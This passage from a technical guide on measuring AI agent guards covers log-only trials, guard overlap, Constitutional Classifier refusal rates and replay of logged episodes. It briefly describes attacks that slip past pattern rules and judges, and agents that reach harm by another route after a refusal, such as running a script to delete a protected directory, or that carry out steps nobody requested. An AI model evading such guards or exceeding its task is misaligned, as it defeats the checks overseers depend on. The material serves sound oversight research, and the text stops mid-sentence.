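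Clearer rules can sometimes improve both error rates. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared short rules with rules that included examples and counterexamples, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. The longer rules raised recall for all 23 available models and reduced false positives for 21. One model's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while its unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 clean actions. A team should therefore read some of the false blocks before raising a threshold to reduce them, because the cause may be a vague rule. Beno also kept part of the data sealed for a final check. A trial needs to hold back some labels in the same way, since a threshold fitted to one set of labels will look better on that set than on new traffic.

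### Errors in the labels

When harm is rare, even a small rate of labeling errors can badly distort the estimate of missed harm. Suppose a model labels the 2,000 unflagged calls and mislabels 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. It then labels about 12 calls harmful, of which 2 are real and 10 are mistakes. Scaling that count up to all unflagged calls gives an estimate of nearly 1,200 missed harms, which lowers the guard's estimated recall from 60% to 20%.

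If the team knows the labeler's error rates, it can correct for them. When the labeler recognizes a share s of harmful calls and wrongly accuses a share e of harmless ones, a reported share q corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{q - e}{s - e}.$$

With q at 0.6%, e at 0.5% and perfect recognition, the formula gives the correct p of 0.1%. But if the team believes that e is 0.4%, it gives 0.2%, and if the team believes 0.6%, it gives zero. Nobody is likely to know e that precisely, so it is easier and safer to have a person recheck the 12 calls that the model labeled harmful. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents' respect for written rules, a human who reviewed an automatic checker's 31 findings blind rejected all of them. Rechecking the positives won't find harm that the model missed, so people also need to read some of the calls it labeled harmless.

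Human reviewers also disagree with each other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) used a set of 224 agent actions that an independent annotator had relabeled without seeing the original labels. The labels differed on 31 actions, or 14%, and the curators discarded those. Discarding disputed actions is reasonable for a benchmark, but on live traffic it would make a guard look better than it is, because the guard still has to decide on them. It is better to report precision as a range. If reviewers agree that 60 of 200 flagged calls are harmful and dispute another 28, precision is between 30% and 44%.

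Reviewers should also judge a mix of flagged and unflagged calls without knowing the guard's verdicts. A reviewer who knows the guard flagged a call may look harder for something wrong with it, which would inflate the estimates of both precision and recall.

### What the guard adds

A guard can correctly flag a harmful request without preventing any harm, because the model would have refused anyway or the tool call would have failed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with chat models. They placed a text guard, WildGuard, in front of two models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal and the request never reaches the model, so they could distinguish the guard's refusals from the model's own by that text.

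| What the guard read | Guard's refusals per 100 requests | Model's refusals per 100 requests | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in deployment. In the third, the guard received a plain text that no real attacker would supply. A published refusal rate for the whole system would not show which component caused the refusals.

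Even the guard's share overstates its effect, because some of the requests it blocks would have failed anyway. For one model and one type of disguise, the guard blocked 28 of 100 requests, but the share of successful attacks fell only from 57% to 48%. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the reduction was 9 to 20 percentage points, and one of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

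The guard's contribution also depends on the model behind it. When Zhang and colleagues put plainly worded harmful requests into images, one model refused most of them without a guard, so an image-reading guard could add little. Another model answered most of them, and the same guard cut the share of successful attacks from 60% to 2%. A team that replaces its model after the trial therefore has to estimate the guard's contribution again, even if the guard's precision and recall stay the same.

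Log-only mode is well suited to estimating how much harm enforcement would prevent, because the log records whether the model refused a flagged request or the tool rejected it. An enforcing guard would hide these outcomes. If 120 of the 300 harmful flagged calls failed for lack of permission, enforcement could prevent harm from at most 180 of them. Counting decision flips doesn't make this correction, because it compares the guard only with other policies, not with what the model or the tool did.

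A guard that replaces human approval should be compared with the person it replaces. A guard with a 17% miss rate can still be an improvement if that person approves almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes tests of whether the tool's guard was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports that the guard matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

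### Whether two guards miss the same actions

Teams often run several guards, hoping that one catches what another misses. If two guards' errors were independent, the share of harmful actions that both miss would be the product of their miss rates. Yang tested this on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The guards were four language-model judges and a layer of 174 pattern rules.

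| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where P_joint is the share that all the guards miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two fully independent guards give n = 2. The two judges in the table come to 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of the protection that a team would expect from multiplying. Judges from different vendors did little better in the cases where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

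The figures suggest that rules and judges miss harmful actions independently, but they don't prove it. There were only seven joint misses, and Yang's planned statistical tests for independence failed. For one of the four pairs, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold negative association to a tenfold positive one. The actions were also written for testing, and no attacker was adapting to the guards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on getting past the judge.

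A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other guards. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions and still caught a few that the judges had missed. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. Even with errors independent of a judge's, it could stop only about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

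A team running several guards in log-only mode can make the same comparison by counting the labeled harmful calls that each guard catches alone. Adding a guard can reduce missed harm but also increase false blocks, because a call is blocked if any one guard flags it. Two guards that each falsely block 0.35% of harmless calls could together block up to 0.7%.

The way we count verdicts that send an action to a person can change the results. One of Yang's judges returned a human-review verdict in 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those verdicts counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which rule was used. A trial should report "hold for a person" in its own column and count it as a catch only if someone will be available to review the action.

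Overlap between judges' misses also affects labeling. Each of the two judges in the table missed 59 harmful actions, and both missed the same 29. If one of them were the guard and the other labeled its unflagged calls, the labeler would find only 30 of the guard's 59 misses. The estimated recall would be too high, and a larger sample would not correct it.

### Refusal rates for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

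Anthropic has published production figures for two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, guards that it trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues' prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They then built an improved version, and Cunningham and colleagues reported on its successor a year later.

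| | Improved version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Guard enforcing? | Apparently not, since the test used sampled conversations | No, it ran in log-only mode |
| Quantity | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | Share of queries flagged |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
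| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |

The 2025 increase amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic described it at the time as not statistically significant. The increase also depended on which subject was forbidden. With the prototype's broader list, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 2026 figure as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the first system. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the guard flagged, including harmful ones. The drop is measured from 0.38%, a figure that, unlike the newer one, excludes flagged requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third.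 Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but took more compute to run.

The 0.05% flag rate is still a useful upper limit on false blocks, since they can't outnumber flags. The guard would wrongly refuse at most 5 in every 10,000 queries, which is a small burden even if every flag were wrong. The flag rate doesn't measure the guard's precision, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but labeling a few hundred flags would narrow that range considerably.

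Serious attempts to build weapons are too rare in ordinary traffic to provide evidence about missed harm, so Anthropic paid people to attack the systems. It counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. Testers found 1 such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues report this as the lowest rate of any system they tested, but it rests on a single vulnerability. If the new system were as vulnerable as the old one, and attempts were independent, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

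## Replaying a guard that ends the episode

In some systems, the verdict counts from the previous section are already a forecast of what enforcement would do. Suppose a guard checks unrelated requests to a translation service. During a log-only trial, the service answers every request. Enforcement would remove the answers to the flagged ones, so 300 correct would-block verdicts mean 300 fewer harmful answers, and 700 false blocks mean 700 requests without a translation. An agent's steps depend on one another, so its log takes more care to interpret. But if the guard ends the episode at its first block, a team can still work out the effect of enforcement by *replay*, applying the guard to the recorded episodes without running the agent again.

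### Decisions that stand alone

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains replay with an image classifier. To find out how a new classifier would have performed on last month's images, an engineer runs it on those images, compares its answers with the correct labels and averages the errors. Replay requires knowing every link between the part that changes and the measured result. The translation guard meets this requirement because the log contains the result of allowing each request, and the team knows that a blocked request gets no answer.

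A recommendation system's log doesn't show what would have happened if the system had made a different choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) faced this problem in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, where they wanted to test new rules for choosing the news article on Yahoo's front page. Their log showed whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. They therefore kept only the visits on which the new rule would have chosen the article the visitor saw. The click rate on those visits is a fair estimate for the new rule if the old system picked articles uniformly at random. With 20 articles to choose from, the method discards 19 visits out of 20.

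Without the random choice, the remaining visits could be a skewed sample. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the danger with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive treatment in 83%, but surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors used it more often on large stones, which are harder to treat. For logs with unequal but known probabilities, Bottou and colleagues weight each event by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. This works only if the old system had some chance of making every choice the new one would make.

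A log-only trial allows every action, so the probability of a block is zero, and weighting the logged data can't show what would happen after one. For the translation guard, the team already knows what happens after a block, so it doesn't need randomization. The allowed requests also aren't a skewed sample, because the service allowed every request.

Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, treats single decisions as the one-step case of a longer process in which each action can change what comes later. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this distinction to guards. If blocking doesn't affect later proposals, the guard's scores and the correct labels determine exactly how few false blocks it can achieve at a given miss rate. If it does, logs from an unguarded agent may not be enough.

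### The first deviation

A guard that ends the episode affects later events only by preventing them. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (Goel, Dann and Brunskill, 2017) shows how much this helps in testing stopping rules. One of its examples is when to buy an airline ticket. A record of a fare from the first day of the search until departure shows what the traveler would have paid under any rule for when to buy. Testing a rule means reading the fares in order until the rule triggers a purchase, then noting the price. Goel and colleagues tried 500 rules on about 1,000 fare histories and used the best one on later departures. Between New York and Minneapolis, their better set of rules gave an average fare of $351, compared with $380 for buying immediately.

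Replay of a stopping guard works the same way. The team goes through a recorded episode in order, works out the new guard's decision at each step, and compares it with the decision in the log. The *first deviation* is the first step at which the two differ. If I_t is what the guard reads at step t, g the new set of rules and g₀ the set that was in force during the trial, the first deviation is

$$\sigma = \min\{t : g(I_t) \neq g_0(I_t)\}.$$

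In the toy episode, the four calls score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.94, the first deviation is at the third call. With a threshold of 0.15 it would be at the second call, and with 0.98 there would be none. A would-block verdict is not a deviation if other rules already in force refused the call, so the first deviation is the episode's first decision flip.

Replay stops at the first deviation, because the guard would have ended the episode there and the later events in the log would not have happened. This also removes the spurious verdict in the earlier example of the agent with a $1,000 budget. The guard would have ended that episode at the second purchase, so replay never reaches the third.

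One log can serve for many thresholds if it is large enough. Goel and colleagues worked out how many full-length records are enough to estimate every rule in a set to within ε at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$n = O\!\left(\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d\log H + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

Here V_max is the largest possible outcome, H is the maximum number of steps, and d measures how flexible the set of rules is, with d equal to 1 for a single threshold on a score. The requirement grows slowly with episode length, since going from 40 steps to 400 increases log H by only about 60%. Halving the error ε takes four times as many episodes. A simpler precaution is to hold back some data, as with the labels in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.94 on an exploratory log from their bash sandbox and tested it on new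 episodes.

### Four conditions

Replay gives the right answer only under conditions that we can't confirm from the log. Zhao and colleagues state four such conditions for a guard that ends the episode. In the table, h_t is everything that happened before step t, u_t is the agent's proposal, a_t is the guard's decision, and L is the episode's outcome in terms of failure, harm and cost. Each component c of the system, such as the agent or a tool, turns inputs into outputs by a rule k_c that may be partly random.

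| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | Tasks, users, agent and tools behave as they did in the trial | k_c(new) = k_c(log) for every c except the guard |
| No anticipation | The guard influences the agent only through decisions it has already made | P(u_t given h_t and g) = P(u_t given h_t) |
| Recomputable guard | The record is enough to work out the guard's decision | a_t = g(I_t), with I_t on record |
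| Declared cost of a stop | The team states in advance what follows a stop | P(L given a stop after h) = b(L given h) |

The first condition is probably the hardest to maintain in production. A vendor can update a model without changing its name, or a tool can start returning different results, and the recorded steps then describe a system that no longer exists. A team can at least shorten the gap between the trial and enforcement, and repeat the replay on recent traffic after any known change.

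A team breaks the no-anticipation condition if it announces the guard in the agent's prompt, a case that a later section takes up.

The third condition seems hard to meet for guards that use a language model, because they may return different verdicts on the same input. If the guard ran in line during the trial with its final settings, the team can use the verdicts it logged. The team has to recompute verdicts if it wants to try a different guard. Zhao and colleagues reran their monitor on one log and reproduced all 3,589 scores, but they had set it to always choose its most likely output and used serving software that keeps outputs independent of other requests in the same batch. A hosted classifier may not reproduce its scores as reliably.

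### Why these conditions are enough

The reasoning comes from medical statistics. In 1986 James Robins published a method, now called the *g-formula*, for mortality studies of workers with long exposure to a hazard. Workers who fall ill tend to leave the job, which ends their exposure, so health affects exposure as well as being affected by it. According to *gfoRmula*, which presents software for such calculations, conventional regression can't adjust properly for this feedback, but estimates based on the g-formula may.

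The formula builds up the outcome of a treatment plan one stage at a time. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives it for three treatment decisions. With two decisions, a₀ and a₁, and a patient whose condition is l₀ before the first and l₁ before the second, the average outcome is

$$E[Y^{a_0,a_1}] = \sum_{l_0}\sum_{l_1} E[Y \mid l_0,a_0,l_1,a_1]\;P(l_1 \mid l_0,a_0)\;P(l_0).$$

The factors, from right to left, are how common each starting condition is, how often it leads to each later condition under the first treatment, and the average outcome after both treatments. Researchers can estimate every factor from records of patients who received those treatments, even if doctors chose the treatments for other reasons.

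*Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* lists three conditions for this. Consistency means that a patient who received the planned treatments had the same outcome as the plan would have produced. Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared. This holds automatically in a log-only trial with no other rules in force, because the trial allows every action. Positivity means that patients with a given history had some chance of receiving each treatment the plan would assign them. A log-only trial violates positivity because it never blocks an action.

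The violation does no damage if a block ends the episode. For an agent, the g-formula gives the probability of a whole episode under guard g as

$$P_g = P(\text{task})\prod_t P(u_t \mid h_t)\;\mathbf{1}[a_t = g(I_t)]\;P(x_t \mid h_t,u_t,a_t),$$

where x_t is the result that the agent gets back and the middle factor is 1 if the decision is the one the guard would make and 0 otherwise. Under a stopping guard, the agent makes another proposal only if the guard has allowed everything so far. Histories of that kind are exactly what the log contains. The only factor missing is what follows the stop, and the team declares that. For a retry guard, the agent's next proposal after the refusal would be missing too.

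### Agreeing, stopped and continuing episodes

Replay sorts every episode into one of three groups. An *agreeing* episode has no deviation, so its logged outcome stands. A *stopped* episode ends at its first deviation and takes the declared outcome. In a *continuing* episode, the new rule departs from the log but the agent goes on. For the probability of harm, Zhao and colleagues' split becomes

$$P_g(\text{harm}) = P_{\log}(\text{harm, agree}) + E_{\log}\big[b(\text{harm}\mid h)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{stop}}\big] + P_g(\text{harm, continue}).$$

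If a guard only ever stops the episode, the last term is zero when the team adds the guard to a system that previously allowed the actions. Many real guards do more than one thing, and may stop the episode over a suspected data leak but only refuse an oversized refund. Replay can then determine the effect of enforcement for the leaks but not for the refunds.

Suppose a log-only trial of a stopping guard covers 10,000 episodes and records 300 would-block verdicts across 120 of them. Under enforcement, the guard would stop each of those 120 episodes at its first would-block verdict, so the other 180 verdicts would not occur. Reviewers find harm in 30 of the 120 flagged episodes and in 20 of the 9,880 unflagged ones. In 12 of the 30, the harm was done before the first flag.

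| Episodes | Number | Harmful in the log | Harmful with the guard enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 9,880 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm before the first flag | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Harm only at the first flag or later | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Flagged, no harm | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 32 |

The guard would have prevented harm in 18 of the 30 harmful episodes it flagged, reducing the harm rate from 0.50% to 0.32%. Discarding all the flagged episodes would give a rate of 20 out of 9,880, or 0.20%, because this also removes the 12 harms that came too early for the guard to prevent.

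The guard's precision also needs recounting, per stop instead of per verdict. Suppose each of the 30 harmful episodes contains five correct verdicts and the 90 harmless ones share the remaining 150 verdicts, all wrong. Half of the verdicts are then correct, but at most 30 of the 120 stops fall in a harmful episode. Harmful episodes tend to set off a guard repeatedly, so precision per verdict can be much higher than precision per stop.

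A false block can prevent harm. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless second call and ends an episode whose fifth call would have deleted a database, the database is saved. The count of prevented harms rightly includes such cases, but they depend on luck and are weak evidence that the guard recognizes danger.

Replay is also statistically efficient because it compares each episode with itself. The estimate of 18 prevented harms has a 95% interval of about 11 to 28. Suppose the team instead found 32 harmful episodes in 10,000 run with the guard enforcing, and 50 in another 10,000 run without it. The difference is again 18, but its interval runs from almost zero to about 36, because chance variation among the unflagged episodes affects both counts.

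Enforcement doesn't alter the unflagged episodes, so the team can estimate the *change* in harm without searching them for missed harm. It only needs to label the 120 flagged episodes, but it must label every call in them, including those the guard didn't flag. Estimating the harm *rate* under enforcement still requires the large random sample of unflagged traffic described in the previous section.

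### Declaring the cost of a stop

Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep the harm and cost recorded before the stop, and assume that no further harm follows. If 70 of the 120 flagged episodes finished their tasks in the log, then under this rule the guard would prevent 18 harms and lose 70 tasks, or about four tasks for each harm prevented.

The assumption that no harm follows a stop is convenient but sometimes false. An agent may have taken a website offline for maintenance and then be stopped before it could bring the site back. Or it may have charged a customer's card without yet making the booking. In the example, 108 of the 120 stops come before any harm. If each of these later led to harm with probability p, the number of harmful episodes under enforcement would be

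$$32 + 108\,p,$$

which equals the original 50 when p is one sixth. Above that, the guard would do more harm than good. Zhao and colleagues made the same calculation for a log of 1,000 episodes, in which the guard would have stopped 372 before any harm. Replay put the harm rate at 3.9%, and keeping it below an illustrative target of 10% required p to be less than about 16%. They did not measure p.

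The declared outcome can depend on what the agent had done before the stop. Ending a run that has only read files does little harm, while ending one halfway through a database migration may leave an engineer with an afternoon of cleanup. A team could sort its flagged episodes into a few such classes and ask the people who would do the cleanup how much work each would take. It should do this before seeing the replay results, because a favorable value for stops can make almost any guard look worthwhile.

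### Recording when the harm happened

The team can separate the 12 early harms from the 18 preventable ones only if the log shows the step at which each harm occurred. Many logs keep only a final label for each episode. If the team had only that label, and no first flag fell on an opening call, it would know only that enforcement prevents between 0 and 30 of the harms. The harm rate under enforcement could be anywhere from 0.20% to 0.50%.

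Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this gap. They replayed a stopping guard on 300 bash episodes that they had not used to choose the threshold, and calculated the lowest upper bound on the harm rate that the log supported with 95% confidence. When the log recorded the timing of harm, 12 episodes counted as harmful and the bound was 6.4%. When it did not, they had to count every episode in which harm might have preceded the stop, which raised the count to 37 and the bound to 15.9%. A team whose approval rule allowed at most 10% harm would have accepted the guard with the first log and rejected it with the second.

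A longer trial would not have closed the gap. In a second log, of 1,000 episodes, the ceiling was 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it. Both are lower than in the first log because the larger sample reduced the uncertainty from chance. But even when the timing is known, up to 39 episodes could have been harmful, and without it up to 94 could have been, so more data of the same kind would only bring the ceilings down towards 3.9% and 9.4%.

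More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that a log is sufficient for replay if any two episodes that look identical in it would also contribute the same outcome under the new guard. A log with only a final label fails this test because it doesn't distinguish harms that occurred before the guard would have ended the episode from harms the guard would have prevented. The rule also shows what a team can leave out of the log. In the 300-episode test, a reduced log with each step's score, harm and cost and the episode's final outcome gave the same 6.4% ceiling as the full record.

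Sometimes a team can reconstruct the timing afterwards. In a simulated airline booking service, where the logged calls fully determine the state of the database, Zhao and colleagues reran their harm checker on those calls and recovered the timing in all 1,200 episodes. This would not work for an agent that acts on live websites or shares a server with other users.

A replay should date each harm to the last point at which stopping the agent would have prevented it. A fraudulent payment may come to light as a chargeback six weeks later, but the agent did the harm when it made the payment. A script that the agent starts at its second call may delete files during the fifth. If stopping the agent doesn't also kill the script, a stop at the third call comes too late, and a replay that dates the harm to the fifth call would wrongly count it as prevented.

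### Replay against live runs

In three settings, Zhao and colleagues compared replay with guards that actually stopped the agent. In the two bash settings, harm means breaking rules, such as those against using the network or changing files outside the workspace. In the airline setting, it means changing a booking in violation of the airline's written policy.

| Setting | Log-only and live episodes | Harm by replay | Harm in live runs | 90% interval for live minus replay |
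|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, smaller agent | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.0% | −2.3 to +0.5 points |
| Bash, larger agent | 1,400 and 1,400 | 23.0–23.3% | 22.4–22.6% | −2.1 to +0.9 points |
| Airline bookings | 1,200 and 1,200 | 46.25% | 46.17% | −2.0 to +1.8 points |

The results for the larger bash agent are ranges because a few episodes had unknown outcomes. All three intervals lie within the margin of three percentage points that Zhao and colleagues fixed in advance. That margin is generous for the smaller bash agent, since it is as large as that agent's live harm rate. The airline result is more informative because the guard's effect is known in both settings, with harm falling by 4.9 points in the replay and 5.0 points in the live runs.

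These agreements mainly confirm that the replay code works and that the sandbox stayed stable. The researchers controlled the model, the tools and the prompt, so most of the conditions held by design. A company can't count on that between a trial in March and enforcement in May. The live runs also ended at the stop and applied the same declared outcome as the replay, so they could not reveal any harm a stop might cause later. The smaller bash agent failed about 87% of its tasks even without a guard, so its results are weak evidence of how much useful work a guard destroys by ending episodes.

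Longer episodes do not undermine the method. Each extra step is another chance for the guard to fire, so the share of agreeing episodes can only fall as episodes get longer. If η_j is the probability of a first deviation at step j for an episode that has agreed until then, the agreeing share after T steps is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-\eta_j).$$

If 1% of episodes leave the agreeing group at each step, about 67% still agree after 40 steps. When the guard ends the episode, those that leave the group have been stopped, so their outcomes are settled too. Zhao and colleagues replayed such a guard on 600 bash episodes of up to 40 steps. The agreeing share fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40, but the estimated harm rate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step on. It would be at most 6.7% if every unknown outcome was harmful. They did not run this guard live on episodes that long, and only 240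 of the 600 episodes reached the fortieth step.

### Stricter and looser guards

A log can be used to test a stopping guard only if that guard is at least as strict as the one enforced when the log was recorded. In the toy episode, a guard enforcing at 0.94 stops the agent at the third call, which scored 0.97, so the log contains two completed calls and a stop. A team can't use this log to find out what a threshold of 0.98 would have done, because that guard would have allowed the third call, and neither its result nor anything after it was ever produced. The log is enough to test a threshold of 0.15, because that guard would have stopped the agent at the second call.

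Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing a guard that blocks every proposal with one that allows every proposal. Suppose the proposals do damage only when some stored information is out of date, and the log doesn't record whether it is. The strict guard produces the same log whether the information is out of date 10% or 90% of the time. After the change, 10% of proposals would do damage in the first case and 90% in the second.

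They therefore advise teams to log under the most permissive guard that is safe, and to replay stricter ones on that log. Log-only mode follows this advice for the new guard, but its log is only as permissive as the rules already in force, so it can't show what would happen if the team removed one of those rules.

Once a stopping guard starts enforcing, new logs can provide evidence for tightening it but not for loosening it, so a threshold that turns out too strict is hard to correct from those logs alone. The original log-only record remains useful for this as long as the system hasn't changed much.

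When one enforcing classifier replaces another, the new one is usually stricter on some episodes and looser on others. Suppose the old classifier stopped 200 of 10,000 episodes, the new one would have let 80 of those continue, and none of the 80 had done harm before being stopped. Replay can determine whether harm would have occurred under the new classifier in the other 9,920 episodes. Anywhere from none to all of the 80 could have become harmful, so the harm rate under the new classifier remains uncertain by 0.8 percentage points. That is more than the unguarded system's total harm rate in the earlier example.

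## When the agent carries on after a refusal

When a retry guard refuses a call, the agent reads the refusal and proposes something else. The log can't show how such an episode would end, because the agent continues from a point that the logged run never reached. The same was true of the 80 episodes that a looser classifier would have let continue.

### After the first refusal

Suppose a retry guard with a threshold of 0.94 is enforcing during the toy episode, whose four calls score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The first two calls run as they did in the log. Because the guard has refused nothing yet, the agent still proposes the third call, which the guard refuses. The log correctly describes the guarded episode up to this point.

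In the log, the agent next read the third call's output and proposed the fourth call. Under enforcement, it reads a refusal instead. It may still propose the logged fourth call, or it may repeat the third, rewrite it, ask the user or give up. The guard scores whatever the agent proposes, so the logged score of 0.30 doesn't predict the next verdict. If the guard allows the new call, that call runs on files that the third call never changed, and the agent reads a result that isn't in the log. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the guarded episode can move further from the log as it goes on.

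In the g-formula from the previous section, the missing factor is the agent's next proposal after a refusal,

$$P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t,\, u_t,\, \text{refuse}).$$

A log in which every call ran has no cases from which to estimate it.

A log may contain some refusals if another rule was already blocking calls during the trial. If that rule refused 500 calls with the message the new guard will use, what the agent did next in each case is some evidence about how it reacts. According to Zhao and colleagues, such cases are sufficient when everything the agent would read under the new guard had some chance of occurring under the old system, and the log records it along with the guard's inputs and the outcomes. This condition is hard to meet because an agent that was refused a payment may react differently from one that was refused a file deletion. Zhao and colleagues did not test the approach.

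### Four sources of error

A team that wants a forecast anyway has two obvious shortcuts. It can treat every refusal as the end of the episode, or it can delete the refused calls and keep the rest of each logged episode. Four things can go wrong, and they don't all bias the forecast in the same direction.

After a refusal, the agent may cause the same harm another way, as in the disk-space example, where it ran a script to delete the protected directory. The log contains no such workarounds, so both shortcuts underestimate harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a mild version of this behaviour. The paper's gate tracks which steps in a project are done, blocked or cancelled, and refuses calls that break the order. When a user asked for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished, the smallest of the three agents carried out the prerequisites,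 which nobody had requested, and then the step itself. The gate allowed every call because each came in the right order.

The agent may also repeat the refused call. The log then understates the number of blocks, the tokens used and, if a person reviews refusals, that person's workload. It can also understate harm, because a guard whose verdicts vary may allow a later attempt.

Some later steps happen only because the first action was allowed. Suppose an agent copies a customer table to a temporary file, compresses the file and uploads it to an outside server. The guard flags the first two calls but misses the upload. If the guard had refused the copy, there would have been nothing to compress or upload. The log therefore has two would-block verdicts, but enforcement might produce only one refusal. If the team estimates the effect of enforcement by deleting the two flagged calls, the upload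 stays in the record, and the team counts a leak that could not have happened under enforcement.

A refusal can prevent useful work, but how much depends on the agent. Some agents find a permitted way to finish the task, and others abandon it. Treating every refusal as the end of the run underestimates the success rate if agents would recover, while deleting the refused calls and keeping the logged result overestimates it if they would give up.

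| What the agent does after the refusal | Refusals counted as stops | Refused calls deleted, the rest kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the harm by another route | Harm too low | Harm too low |
| Repeats the call | Blocks and cost too low, and harm too low if a repeat gets through | The same |
| Drops later steps that needed the call | No error | Blocks and harm too high |
| Finishes the task in a permitted way | Success too low | Little or no error |
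| Gives up | No error | Success too high |

These errors can partly cancel, but a team has no way of checking from the log whether they do.

### Bounds on harm

A team can still work out the lowest and highest harm rates that are compatible with the log. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 episodes. A retry guard would have refused a call in 100 of them before any harm occurred, and 20 of the other 900 were harmful. If p is the share of the 100 open episodes that would end in harm under enforcement, the harm rate is

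$$q = \frac{20 + 100\,p}{1000}.$$

Counting every refusal as a stop assumes that p is zero and gives a rate of 2%. If every refused agent went on to do harm, the rate would be 12%. The log is compatible with any rate in that range, and a longer trial would not narrow it.

The logged outcomes of the 100 open episodes don't help, because they come from agents whose calls ran. Suppose 60 of those episodes ended in harm in the log, and the unguarded system's overall harm rate was 8%. Enforcement could cut that rate to 2% or raise it to 12%, and would raise it if p were above 60%.

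The range narrows if the team assumes that a refusal never causes harm in an episode that was harmless in the log. Under that assumption, p can't exceed 60% and the harm rate can't exceed 8%. But the assumption rules out the possibility that the guard makes matters worse, which is one of the things the team wants to find out. Blocked agents do sometimes try riskier commands, so it's safer to report the full range and state separately how the assumption would narrow it.

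The range tends to widen as episodes get longer, because fewer of them match the log throughout. In the 600 long bash episodes from the previous section, the bounds on harm under a retry guard widened from 1.8–3.0% after one step to 4.3–47.3% after 40. The bounds are narrow after one step because an agent whose only step has been refused has no further chance to do harm.

### Why a better analysis of the log doesn't help

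Ray uses two imaginary two-step systems to prove that the problem lies in the data rather than the method. Without a guard, both systems produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and the judge that scores their actions is equally accurate on both. They differ only after a guard blocks the first violation. In the first system the episode then ends safely, while in the second the agent proposes a new violation. Preventing all harm therefore takes one block in the first system and two in the second. Since the unguarded data are identical, no estimator that uses only those data can give the right number of blocks for both.

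The proof concerns what Ray calls the frontier, the smallest loss from blocking at which a guard can keep unsafe episodes below a given rate. The proof applies only if both systems are real possibilities. A team that has watched its agent respond to refusals may be able to rule one out. This is a good reason to collect a few refusals early, even in a test environment.

Ray's analysis also changes how a team should choose a threshold. The earlier rule weighed the cost c of a false block against the cost m of a missed harm, and assumed that a block simply removes the action. If the agent carries on, the guard should block an action that is harmful with probability p when

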